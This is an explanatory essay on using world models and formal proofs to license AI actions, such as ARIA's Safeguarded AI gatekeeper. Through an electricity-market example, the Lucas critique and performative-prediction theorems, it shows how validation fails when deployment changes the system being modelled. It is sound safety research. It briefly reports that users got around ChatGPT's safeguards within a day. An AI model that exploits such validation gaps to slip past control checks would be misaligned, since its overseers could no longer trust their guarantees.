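# How acting on a world model changes the system it describes, and what this means for validation

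## World models that approve actions, and what validation assumes

A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's environment changes, including in response to the system's own actions. Engineers already use such descriptions to design controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars. Some AI safety researchers also want to use them to approve an AI system's actions, allowing an action only if the world model predicts an acceptable result.

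Using a world model to approve actions works only as well as the model does, and people usually judge a model by comparing its predictions with observations. That comparison is harder to interpret when the environment contains people, firms or markets. They respond to what the AI system does, and often to the rule behind its actions, so introducing the system changes the environment that earlier observations describe. Economists and sociologists have argued about versions of this problem since the 1920s. Machine learning researchers took it up in 2020 under the name performative prediction.

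### How a world model grants a licence to act

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the general form of the proposal. They want AI systems to carry a quantitative safety guarantee, as bridges and aircraft do, because testing can find failures but cannot rule them out. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day. Their guarantee relies on a world model and two other components. A safety specification formally defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

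In a hypothetical case, a city hands its electricity buying to an AI system. Every day the system bids in an auction for each hour of the next day. It can shift some purchases between hours because it also controls batteries, water pumps and the charging of the city's buses. Each hour's price is the offer of the most expensive generator needed to meet demand. The safety specification might require the chance of the city running short of power or exceeding its budget in a year to stay below 1 in 10,000. The world model predicts hourly prices and supply. Engineers fitted it to five years of market records, from a period when the AI system was not bidding and a supplier bought a steady amount of electricity for the city.

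The verifier looks for a proof that the system's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, meets the specification in the modelled market. If the verifier finds one, the system receives a licence to act, based on the world model's prediction that the result will be acceptable. The licence can cover a whole policy in advance, or the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. A licence can also expire, so that the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

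Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan for a British research programme on the idea, writes the licence as an explicit condition. For every starting condition in a family of plausible ones, the probability of an unsafe course of events must stay below a set bound; if a proof establishes this, deploy the system. His sample specification, put into words, is:

P(someone comes to harm with the AI controller, and would not have if the AI had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

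The calculation runs the world model twice, once with the controller and once without it. Records from before deployment cover only the world without the controller, so everything about the world with it comes from the model.

The proof does not close that gap, because it covers only the controller and the model. *Funded projects*, a page from ARIA, the agency that pays for the British programme, describes proof certificates as efficiently checkable arguments that a controller combined with a world model satisfies its specification. A correct certificate for the city's buyer therefore shows that the buyer meets its specification in the modelled market, and whether this holds in the real market depends on how well the model matches it.

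Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options from no world model, through black-box simulators and causal models that human experts have audited, to models connected to the laws of physics by a proof. They expect one AI system to mix these, with rigorous models of its own sensors and weaker ones of the people around it (for whom they suggest a set of possible behaviours instead of a single prediction). They doubt that engineers can write an accurate model of human users or the world economy by hand, and expect such models to come from machine learning or some other automatic method. The model would then rely most on past data for the parts of the environment most likely to respond to the AI system. Leaving those parts out would not solve this problem. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that the unforeseen consequences of AI actions fall on the social world as much as on the physical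 one, so a model of physics alone cannot serve as a guardrail.

### The British programme in 2026

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The 2024 plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI safeguard that would admit only systems with a valid proof, and aimed for a demonstration in at least one narrow domain. Balancing an electricity grid was one candidate. It is an attractive one because Britain's National Grid spends over £3 billion a year on balancing, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*.

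The programme has since changed course twice. Dalrymple stopped the search for a team to develop specialised machine learning because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway, as he explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). In a new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and considers a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now gives priority to cybersecurity. ARIA's programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million between them, and ARIA has dropped a planned call for applications that control physical and operational processes. The programme ends in late 2027.

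Software is a kinder setting for this method than a market. A processor executes an instruction in the same way whether or not anyone has proved a theorem about it. Attackers do adapt, but a proof that covers every possible input also covers the inputs that attackers pick. (They have still broken into verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which is a failure of the world model.)

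However, Ammann still lists social systems such as energy dispatch and supply chains among the possible applications. For scientific models, including macroeconomic ones, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. This is a much weaker goal, since a consistent model of an economy can be wrong about the economy. One existing project, *ARIA SAGEflex*, is close to the example of the city's electricity buyer. It concerns AI agents that coordinate flexible electricity use at the edge of the grid. According to its project page, grid operators have not adopted such agents because they lack safety guarantees.

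### What validation checks

Validation means checking a model's predictions against observations of the real system, for a stated use. This is separate from the verifier's task of comparing the AI system with the model.

The words "for a stated use" matter because no model is accurate about everything. A model's context of use is the decisions, conditions and scale for which people intend to rely on it, and Dalrymple and colleagues make the necessary level of detail depend on this context. Scale is easy to overlook. Suppose a village and the city use the same price model. The village buys one megawatt, which doesn't affect the market price, while the city buys five hundred. The model may be valid for the village but misleading for the city, because the city's purchase could change the price.

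To validate their model, the city's engineers would probably fit it to the first four years of records, predict the fifth, and compare the predictions with the records. Small errors would be good evidence that the model describes the market in the fifth year. To treat them as evidence about next year, the engineers must also assume that the system will be the same when they use the model as it was when they tested it.

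Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this premise, writing that any empirical evaluation assumes the inputs used for validation are similar enough to those in deployment. If an autonomous car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, one may conclude that its failure rate in the same conditions is probably below one in a million miles. But human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, and then the test conditions no longer match those on the road.

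Bridge engineers rely on the same premise, and it mostly holds for them. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Theory could do this because a steel girder carries the same load whether or not anyone has simulated it. The responses that bridge engineers do encounter tend to come from people, as when a new crossing attracts traffic.

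Acting on a forecast of electricity prices can change those prices. Suppose the records show an average price of £40 per megawatt-hour at 3 a.m., so the AI system moves 300 megawatts of pumping and bus charging to that hour. Meeting the extra demand requires more expensive generators, and the price rises to £55. The £40 forecast was accurate throughout the record, but it fails on the first night the system acts on it because the system's own demand raises the price. A few weeks later, the generators' traders may notice that a large buyer appears every night at 3 a.m. and raise their offers.

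### Performative models and reflexive systems

A prediction or model is performative if its use changes what it predicts. A system is reflexive if its members act on beliefs or models about that same system. The electricity example has both properties, but one can occur without the other. The price forecast was performative because acting on it raised the price from £40 to £55. That rise didn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the buyer, because it came from extra demand meeting a limited supply of cheap power. The traders' later response did depend on beliefs, and the market was reflexive in this way long before the city's AI system joined it.

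Acting on a prediction can make it more accurate (self-fulfilling) or less accurate (self-defeating). *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the self-fulfilling example of a video platform that predicts a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A forecast of light traffic on a road is self-defeating if drivers switch to that road. The city's price forecast is also self-defeating.

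The idea dates back to at least 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with authority and reach would cause activity that altered the outcome. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not produce valid forecasts. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts, and illustrated it with a bank that fails because its depositors believe a false rumour that it is failing. The investor George Soros made reflexivity a theme of his writing on markets. *Soros's Reflexivity Concept in a Complex World* (2013) describes his version as two feedback loops between a cognitive function, by which people try to understand their situation, and a manipulative one, by which they try to change it. Soros (2014), in *Fallibility, reflexivity and the human uncertainty principle*,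 agrees up to a point with critics who find this obvious, but says he is interested in how thoroughly economists have ignored it.

Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome varies continuously with the published forecast, at least one forecast will come true after it is published. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always find such predictions efficiently, however people respond, provided the outcomes are bounded. It also proves that these predictions can match outcomes on average yet explain none of the variation in them. This second result is a problem for validation, because agreement between forecast and outcome no longer shows that the forecast was any good.

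*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises a scheme from the sociologist of finance Donald MacKenzie, who distinguishes models that people merely use, models that change behaviour, and models that make the world resemble them. The best-known example of the last kind comes from MacKenzie's work with Yuval Millo on a formula for pricing options, which became accurate as traders adopted it. A safety case has to cover any model that changes behaviour, whether the change makes the model more or less accurate.

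### Should a good world model not predict the response?

One objection is that a world model takes actions as inputs, so a well-built one already includes the higher price in its prediction for "buy 300 megawatts at 3 a.m.", and the problem disappears. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the AI system that bear on the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann, a co-author, said that a powerful system would probably push the world into unforeseen conditions simply by being transformative.

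The objection holds for part of the response. Demand rose by hundreds of megawatts on cold nights in the record, and a model can learn from those nights how steeply the price climbs. But traders had no reason on those nights to expect a buyer that follows a fixed rule. One world model might assume that generators keep making offers as they always have, while another assumes that they study the new buyer and charge more in the hours it prefers. Both models make identical predictions for the five recorded years, because there was no such buyer then. More data from those years cannot help choose between them, yet they disagree about the quantity on which the licence depends. Macroeconomists know a closely related argument as the Lucas critique.

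Dalrymple and colleagues would answer that a world model should include uncertainty about itself. In a simple case they give, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For hourly steps over a year, n is 8,760, so with an ε of 1 in 10,000 the guaranteed probability of safety is only about 42%. To support the city's specification, ε would have to be about 1 in 88 million. Five years of records contain fewer than 44,000 hours, which is too few to establish such a low error rate even for the market without the buyer, and none of those hours come from the market with the buyer in it.

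They also defend the approach more broadly, arguing that every strategy for safe AI rests on some assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least puts them in writing. This seems correct and is a real advantage, since a regulator can challenge a written assumption about how generators will behave. But the evidence for that assumption has to come from sources such as economic theory, markets where similar buyers already trade, or a trial in which the system first buys for a few streets, rather than from the old price records.

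## The mathematics of performative prediction

How far the old price records can mislead the city depends on how much the market moves once the AI system starts to buy. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) introduced a mathematical framework for describing this kind of movement and proving results about it. The paper covers predictive models in general, such as a bank's model of which borrowers will default. The framework applies equally to a world model that approves actions, since acting on that model also changes later data.

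### From a fixed distribution to a distribution map

Supervised learning normally assumes that all data come from one fixed probability distribution. A model has parameters θ, a list of numbers that determine its predictions. Training looks for the θ with the lowest expected loss, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. In this setup, the choice of θ does not affect the data.

Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data that appear after someone deploys the model with parameters θ. In the electricity example, the five years of records come from D(θ₀), where θ₀ stands for the old supplier's steady purchases. The market with the AI buyer in it produces D(θ). A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

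PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with the data point z drawn from D(θ)

The difficulty arises because the parameters now appear in both the loss ℓ and the distribution. This also means that a model can be "best" in two senses. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all available models. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. The two senses coincide if the distribution doesn't depend on which model is deployed.

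The theory also uses the Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance, to measure how strongly the data respond. If each distribution is a heap of earth spread over the possible data points, the distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it travels. The old and new price distributions are £15 apart if the 3 a.m. price rises by £15 every night, and also if it rises by £30 on a random half of the nights.

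A distribution map has sensitivity ε if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

where W is the Wasserstein distance and ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters. (This ε is unrelated to the per-step error probability in the previous section, which happens to have the same letter.) An ε of zero means that the data do not respond at all. Suppose the city's policy has a single parameter, the number of megawatts it moves to 3 a.m. If moving 300 megawatts raises the price by £15, then ε is at least £0.05 per megawatt.

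### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a biased coin, which can stand for borrowers who repay (Y = 1) or default (Y = 0). Borrowers belong to one of two groups, X = +1 or X = −1. The model forecasts a repayment probability of ½ + θX, while the true probability is

P(Y = 1) = ½ + μX + εθX

The term μX is a real difference between the groups, and εθX is the effect of the forecast. If ε is positive, the forecast is self-fulfilling, for instance because the bank gives people with high scores cheaper loans, which are easier to repay. If ε is negative, the forecast is self-defeating, perhaps because the bank lends these people more and the larger debt is harder to repay. The absolute value of ε is the sensitivity of the map.

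Suppose μ is 0.2 and the past data were collected while θ = 0 was in use, a model that gave everybody a score of one half. In those data, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second repaid. The best fit is θ = 0.2, which forecasts exactly these rates. Its squared loss on the old data is 0.210, all from the randomness of individual outcomes, so no other model could have a lower loss on them.

The table shows the first group's rates after deployment, for a self-fulfilling and a self-defeating response of equal strength. The second group's rates mirror them.

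| ε | Model | θ | Forecast rate | Actual rate | Loss once deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Fitted to old data | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.194 |
| 0.2 | Stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.188 |
| 0.2 | Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |
| −0.2 | Fitted to old data | 0.200 | 70.0% | 66.0% | 0.226 |
| −0.2 | Stable | 0.167 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.222 |
| −0.2 | Optimal | 0.143 | 64.3% | 67.1% | 0.221 |

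The fitted model's forecast misses the new repayment rate by four percentage points under either response, which adds only 0.0016 to the loss. Most of the change in loss comes from how predictable the borrowers are. When 74% of a group repay, its members are easier to predict than when 70% do, so the loss falls from 0.210 to 0.194 even though the forecast is now wrong. When 66% repay, they are harder to predict, and the loss rises to 0.226. A better score after deployment is therefore poor evidence that a model describes the new situation correctly.

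The stable model is at μ/(1 − ε), and its forecasts match what happens. The optimal model is at μ/(1 − 2ε). For ε = 0.2, its forecast for the first group is almost seven points too high. It still has the lowest loss because its exaggerated forecasts make borrowers more predictable, which outweighs the error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower performative risk. Learning means fitting current conditions well, and steering means pushing the data towards a distribution that is easier to predict. A developer who selects models by their accuracy in use rewards both and cannot distinguish them using accuracy figures alone.

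### What a validation score misses

Validation on old records estimates the loss of the new model θ on D(θ₀). The city wants to know its loss on D(θ). The two are related by an identity that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner themselves call a tautology:

PR(θ) = loss of θ on D(θ₀) + [loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(θ₀)]

The term in brackets is the performative error, and old records contain no information about it. It is possible to limit its size, however, if the loss is L-Lipschitz in the data, which means that moving a data point by some distance changes the loss by at most L times that distance. A classical result, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, then limits the change in expected loss to L times the Wasserstein distance between the distributions. Combining this with the definition of sensitivity gives

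|performative error| ≤ L · ε · ‖θ − θ₀‖

For the fitted coin model, the loss is 0.09 when a borrower does what most of the group do and 0.49 otherwise, so L is 0.4. The sensitivity is 0.2 and the model has moved by 0.2 from θ₀ = 0. The product of these three numbers is 0.016. The loss moved by exactly this amount in each direction, so the bound can't be tightened without further assumptions.

None of the three factors in the performative error depends on the number of records. With 100 old borrowers, the standard error of the validated loss is about 0.018, large enough to hide the performative error. With 10,000 it is about 0.002, and with a million about 0.0002. More data from D(θ₀) therefore make the engineers more confident in an estimate that approaches 0.210, the loss among old borrowers, while the loss in use will be 0.194 or 0.226.

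The engineers also cannot work out from the old records which of the two losses to expect, just as five years of prices could not show how the electricity traders would respond. The old records were collected at θ = 0, where the term εθX vanishes. To estimate ε from data, the engineers need observations under at least two different models and some reason to think that nothing else changed in between.

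The bound implies that a validation record can carry over to a new policy that stays close to the old one, provided there is a credible upper limit on ε. Suppose the city scores its price forecasts by their absolute error, for which L is 1, and the validated average error is £2. If ε is £0.05 per megawatt, moving 300 megawatts could add up to £15 of performative error, so the average error in use could be as high as £17. Moving 3 megawatts could add at most 15 pence.

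It is much less helpful for the kind of safety specification described in the first section, which limits the probability of a bad event. The corresponding loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary, so no finite L exists. Suppose for simplicity that the budget is a cap on the price per megawatt-hour. We can still get a bound by counting near misses: the chance of breaking the cap after deployment is at most the old chance of coming within a margin m of it, plus the Wasserstein distance divided by m. To keep that last term at 1 in 10,000 or less, the margin must be at least 10,000 times the distance, which is £150,000 per megawatt-hour for a £15 shift. The margin has to be this large because the Wasserstein distance measures only average movement, and an average of £15 is compatible with no change on nearly every night and a ruinous price on a few.

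### When retraining settles down

Developers usually deal with shifting data by retraining on the newest records. Perdomo and colleagues study an idealised version, in which the developer repeatedly deploys a model, waits for the data distribution to shift in response, and then fits the best model to the new distribution. Their central theorem gives a condition under which this process converges, using two constants besides ε.

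The first constant, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters change. A γ-strongly convex loss is shaped like a bowl with at least this much curvature everywhere, so the loss rises quickly as the parameters move away from their best values. The second constant, β, limits how much the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters can change when a data point moves by one unit. If β is large, small changes in the data can move the best model a long way.

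The theorem states that if ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique performatively stable model from any starting point. After t rounds,

‖θₜ − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ · ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖

where θ_PS is the stable model.

The proof compares two deployments, θ and θ′. Call the models that retraining returns after them G(θ) and G(θ′). By the definition of sensitivity, the two data distributions lie at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart. Consider the simple case where G(θ′) lies at the bottom of its bowl, so that the slope there is zero on the data from θ′. On the data from θ, the slope at that same point can be at most β times the distance between the distributions, or βε‖θ − θ′‖. But in a bowl with curvature γ, a point with a small slope must be close to the bottom: its distance from G(θ) is at most the slope divided by γ. Together these steps give

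‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) · ‖θ − θ′‖

If εβ/γ is below 1, every round of retraining brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that retraining leaves exactly one model unchanged, and that repeated retraining converges to that model.

In the coin example, each refit returns μ + εθ, so the factor is ε. For ε = 0.2, retraining produces 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards 0.25. The number of rounds a real system needs depends heavily on this factor. With a factor of 0.5, the distance to the stable model shrinks a thousandfold in ten rounds, but with 0.9 this takes 66. Each round requires a full deployment and then a wait for people to react. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) consider repeated retraining practical only where a simulator can easily supply the responses. However, a simulator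 already contains an assumed distribution map.

Perdomo and colleagues also give an example in which retraining alternates forever between two forecasts. The model is a single forecast θ between 0 and 1, with squared loss. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is one half or more, and 1 if it is below one half. For example, drivers might avoid a road when the forecast of congestion is high and crowd onto it when the forecast is low. If the first forecast is 0, the road fills up, so the retrained model forecasts 1. Then everybody avoids the road, so the next model forecasts 0. No stable model exists. The lowest loss a forecaster can achieve is one quarter, by always forecasting one half.

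This map breaks the sensitivity condition, since an arbitrarily small change in θ near one half flips the outcome. But retraining can also fail to converge when the outcome responds only weakly to θ. In another example, the outcome is εθ, where ε can be arbitrarily small, and the loss is linear in θ instead of bowl-shaped. The θ that minimizes the loss on the data is then always at one end of the allowed range, so retraining jumps between 1 and −1.

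The same thing could happen to the city's buyer. Suppose that power costs £40 at 3 a.m. and £45 at 4 a.m., that the AI system's purchase of 300 megawatts raises the price by £15 in whichever hour it buys, and that the engineers retrain the model every week on the previous week's prices. In the first week the system buys at 3 a.m. and pays £55. The retrained model then predicts £55 at 3 a.m. and £45 at 4 a.m., so the system switches to 4 a.m. and pays £60. A week later it switches back. Every model fits the previous week's prices perfectly and is £15 wrong about both hours in the following week. If the price increase is proportional to the amount bought, splitting the purchase evenly between the two hours would have cost about £50 on average, but weekly retraining never leads the system to do this.

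### A stable model can be one of the worst

Convergence seems to help validation, because a stable model needs no refitting after the system responds to its forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues give some support for this by showing that, if the loss is L-Lipschitz in the data, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. When the response is weak, a stable model is therefore nearly as good as an optimal one.

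Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed how little this can be worth. In their example the data point is z = εθ and the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = (γ/2)θ² − βθz

Substituting z gives a performative risk of (γ/2 − εβ)θ². The only stable model is θ = 0. If ε is greater than γ/(2β), the coefficient is negative, so θ = 0 has the highest risk of any model. The retraining theorem still guarantees that retraining converges to θ = 0 as long as ε is below γ/β.

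For example, suppose a video platform promotes a new genre with strength θ, between 0 and 1. Promotion creates an audience, z = 0.75θ. The platform earns θz and the promotion costs it θ²/2, which is the example with β = γ = 1 and the sign of the loss reversed. At full strength, the audience is 0.75 and the net benefit is 0.25. An analyst who takes that audience as given will calculate that reducing the strength to 0.75 would raise the benefit to 0.28. But when the platform does this, part of the audience leaves and the benefit falls to 0.14. The next refit recommends 0.56, which yields 0.08. Each change should raise the benefit according to the latest data but lowers it in practice, and both the promotion and the benefit approach zero.

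At that point validation would find nothing wrong, because the model correctly predicts no audience for the genre and no other model fits the data better. The guarantee that stable and optimal models lie close together still holds, but it allows them to be 1.5 apart in a range only 1 wide. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear their opinions confirmed but don't learn how those opinions would fare elsewhere.

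Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that one can check stability by collecting data under current conditions, fitting the best model to them, and seeing whether it beats the deployed one. Checking optimality would require knowing the loss of every other model on the data that model would produce. A regulator who requires a deployed model to match current data is requiring stability, and may believe that a stable model is also optimal.

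Miller and colleagues also identify conditions under which performative risk is itself bowl-shaped, so a developer can find the optimum by trying out models and adjusting gradually. This holds if ε is below γ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining, and if deploying a compromise between two models produces data on which losses are no higher than on a mixture of the two models' data. For some maps in which the response is linear in θ, performative risk is bowl-shaped however strong the response is. When ε is between the two thresholds, retraining may converge reliably to a bad model, as it does on the video platform.

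### What the framework assumes, and what later work relaxes

All of these results assume that the distribution map is fixed, so deploying the same model in March and in October must produce the same data, whatever the developer deployed in between. The map also gives only the final state, after people have finished reacting, and not how long that takes. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, traffic may adjust to a new navigation system within hours, while borrowers can take years to learn what a bank's model rewards.

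Researchers describe slow reactions by letting the new distribution depend on both the model and the previous distribution. In a simple version, a fixed share of the people who have not yet reacted do so in each period. In the self-defeating coin example, the loss eventually rises from 0.210 to 0.226. If a tenth of the remaining borrowers react each month, the loss is 0.212 after one month and 0.220 after ten. A check after one month would detect only a tenth of the performative error and could easily be mistaken for a successful validation.

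The world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) represent this by letting a share α of the data come from an outside source that drifts over time and does not respond to the model. When α is constant, the condition for retraining relaxes to ε < γ/((1 − α)β), so if half of the data don't respond to the model, retraining can tolerate twice the sensitivity. But the stable model now moves as the outside source drifts, and the loss that accumulates from lagging behind it grows with the total distance it moves. Outside changes also make validation harder. If the 3 a.m. price rises after the city's buyer arrives and the price of gas has risen in the same month, the records alone don't show how much of the increase the buyer caused.

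Another assumption is that people respond to the model's parameters. Most borrowers never see a bank's parameters and know only their score or the bank's decision. Some researchers therefore define sensitivity through a model's outputs, and *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) defines it through the difference in prediction errors between two distributions that models have produced. These definitions suit neural networks better, since two networks can have very different parameters and behave identically.

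The assumption of smooth change is probably the most fragile. A school may help every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and a bank may refuse every applicant who scores below one. A tiny change in the model then moves some people across the cutoff and changes their treatment completely. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), which studies lending, notes that such thresholds can break the sensitivity condition and that few researchers have examined this case. A proof-based licence is also a threshold, because it either allows an action or blocks it.

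Outside the conditions of the retraining theorem, finding a single stable model can be computationally hard. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding one to within a similarly small error is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which nobody knows an efficient method. This is true even for a squared loss and a response that is linear in the parameters. Developers could try to bring the ratio below 1 by penalizing large parameters, which increases γ, but this may remove the meaningful solutions. For example, a coin model with a heavy enough penalty gives everybody a score close to one half.

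*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids both obstacles by allowing the developer to pick at random from several models. Such a mixture is called stable if, on the data it produces, no single model would have had a lower average loss. Many ordinary learning algorithms lead to a stable mixture, and the proof needs no assumption about how people respond. One such algorithm retrains on all data so far instead of only the latest round. On the road that fills up whenever the forecast is low, its forecasts are 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, and the large swings die out.

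In the same example, the forecasts settle around one half and the road is full about half of the time, so the forecasts are right on average but do not help tell a full day from an empty one. Perdomo had already found this weakness in forecasts that come true. A stable mixture, like a single stable model, can also have a high performative risk.

Another obstacle was the number of models that the developer had to deploy, which rose steeply with the precision required. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces this number to roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of the precision, still for any response. That is manageable for a model with a handful of parameters, but a world model with millions of parameters would need millions of deployments, so a developer would have to restrict the search to a few adjustable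 quantities. The paper also shows that if εβ/γ is at most 1, the average of the models in a suitable mixture is a stable model.

Even with these advances, the size of ε in real markets and institutions remains an open question. In principle, researchers could measure a distribution map by deploying many models and recording the data that follow each one. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has done this, which they attribute to the method being slow, expensive, sometimes unethical, and informative only about the models deployed. Most experiments in the field therefore take a real dataset and add an invented response to it, as Perdomo and colleagues did in their simulation of loan applicants. The theorems show how the performative error depends on ε, but estimating ε requires observing how people actually behave.

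## When people and institutions adapt to a decision rule

Records of how people behave can still mislead if they only show responses to isolated actions. The city's price model can use data from past cold nights to estimate how far an extra 300 megawatts raises the price. Its estimates may be accurate for every such night but wrong for a system that buys 300 megawatts every night, because generators can come to expect the purchases.

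Sellers could respond to a predictable buyer by raising or lowering their prices. A trading firm might need to spend £20,000 on analysis to find out how far it can raise its offer without losing the sale. If the higher price earns an extra £1,000 a night, the analysis isn't worth doing for a single purchase, but it pays for itself in 20 nights if the buyer returns every night. But a power station that expects a buyer at 3 a.m. may keep running overnight, which saves the cost of a restart and allows it to offer a lower price.

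The effect of an action therefore depends on the rule that people believe produced it. A verifier that licenses the city's purchases one at a time could have sound evidence about isolated purchases and still end up approving a nightly rule that nobody has evaluated.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas made this distinction central to macroeconomics. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), he criticised the large statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. With these models, economists estimated how households and firms had reacted to past taxes, incomes and prices, and assumed that these reactions would stay the same under a new policy. Lucas objected that people base their reactions on what they expect to happen, and that a new policy changes those expectations.

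His best-known case concerns inflation. In a simplified form, the percentage by which output exceeds its trend is

output = b × (inflation − expected inflation)

Firms produce more when prices rise unexpectedly, because each firm sees the price of its own product before it learns about prices elsewhere and mistakes part of the rise for stronger demand for its product.

Let b be 0.5, and let inflation vary randomly around 2%, so everybody expects 2%. Output is 1% above trend in a year with 4% inflation and 1% below in a year with none. An economist who plots these data finds a stable line, output = 0.5 × inflation − 1, and adding earlier years' inflation doesn't improve the fit. According to this line, 6% inflation would keep output 2% above trend. But if the government makes 6% its permanent target, people come to expect 6%, and the gain is 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0.

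The economist estimated b correctly, since an inflation surprise of one point still raises output by 0.5%. The mistake was treating the constant term as a fixed property of the economy. It equals −0.5 times the inflation people expect, so it was −1 under the old policy, when they expected 2%, and is −3 under the new one.

Even b can change, because in Lucas's model it depends on how much of the unexpected variation in prices comes from demand for particular products rather than general inflation. If the two sources have equal variances, a firm attributes half of a surprising price rise to demand for its own product. If the government then tries to exploit this response with larger inflation surprises and the variance of inflation triples, the firm attributes only a quarter of the rise to its own product, and b falls by half.

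Economists had already used most of the major models to test whether permanently higher inflation changes unemployment, and all of those models implied that it does. Lucas showed that such a test can find a lasting effect where none exists. Suppose that 60% of any deviation in inflation from its average carries over to the next year and that people know this. A fitted model of output will then have a coefficient of 0.5 on this year's inflation and −0.3 on last year's. Their sum, 0.2, suggests that each point of permanently higher inflation permanently raises output by 0.2%. But the −0.3 only reflects how people forecast inflation under the old policy, and a permanent increase in inflation would not raise output.

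### The same tax credit under two rules

Lucas's example of an investment tax credit shows the difference between an action and a policy even more directly. Whether the credit is permanent or temporary, the government takes the same action this year by paying part of the cost of new machines. Economists had estimated the effect on investment by assuming that firms expected any such credit to be permanent. But governments often want a temporary credit, so that firms invest during a recession instead of later.

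A firm whose capital costs 14% a year buys a $100 machine that loses 15% of its value each year (these are Lucas's rates). Leaving other taxes aside, using the machine for a year costs the firm $114 minus the $85 the machine is worth afterwards, or $29. A permanent 10% tax credit reduces the purchase price to $90, but it also makes used machines cheaper, because buyers can always get a new one for $90. The machine is then worth $76.50 after a year, so using it costs $26.10, only $2.90 less than without the credit.

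Now suppose each credit lasts one year, with an average of five years between credits. A firm that buys with the credit pays $90 and has a machine worth the full $85 a year later, so the year's use costs only $17.60. A firm that buys without it runs a one-in-five risk that a new credit will reduce the machine's value, which raises the expected cost to $30.70. Introducing the credit therefore lowers the cost of using a machine by $13.10, about 4.5 times as much as the permanent credit does. In Lucas's model, the effect on the amount of capital firms want is larger by the same factor. If the credit comes and goes even more often, the factor approaches seven.

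He expected a more realistic treatment of delays to reduce the 4.5 somewhat. In the inflation case, the old models predicted a benefit that didn't exist, while here they underestimated one several times over. So knowing that people will adapt to a rule isn't enough to tell whether a model overestimates or underestimates the rule's benefit.

### Why good forecasts did not settle the matter

Lucas granted that the models he criticised forecast the next few quarters well. He attributed this partly to forecasters' habit of lowering an equation's constant term by the average error when its predictions had been too high for several quarters. This adjustment keeps the next forecast accurate while the economy drifts, but doesn't show where the economy would drift under another policy. Lucas noted that estimated trade-offs between inflation and unemployment had roughly forecast the first phase of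 the inflation of his time, but not the adverse shift in the trade-off that this inflation led to.

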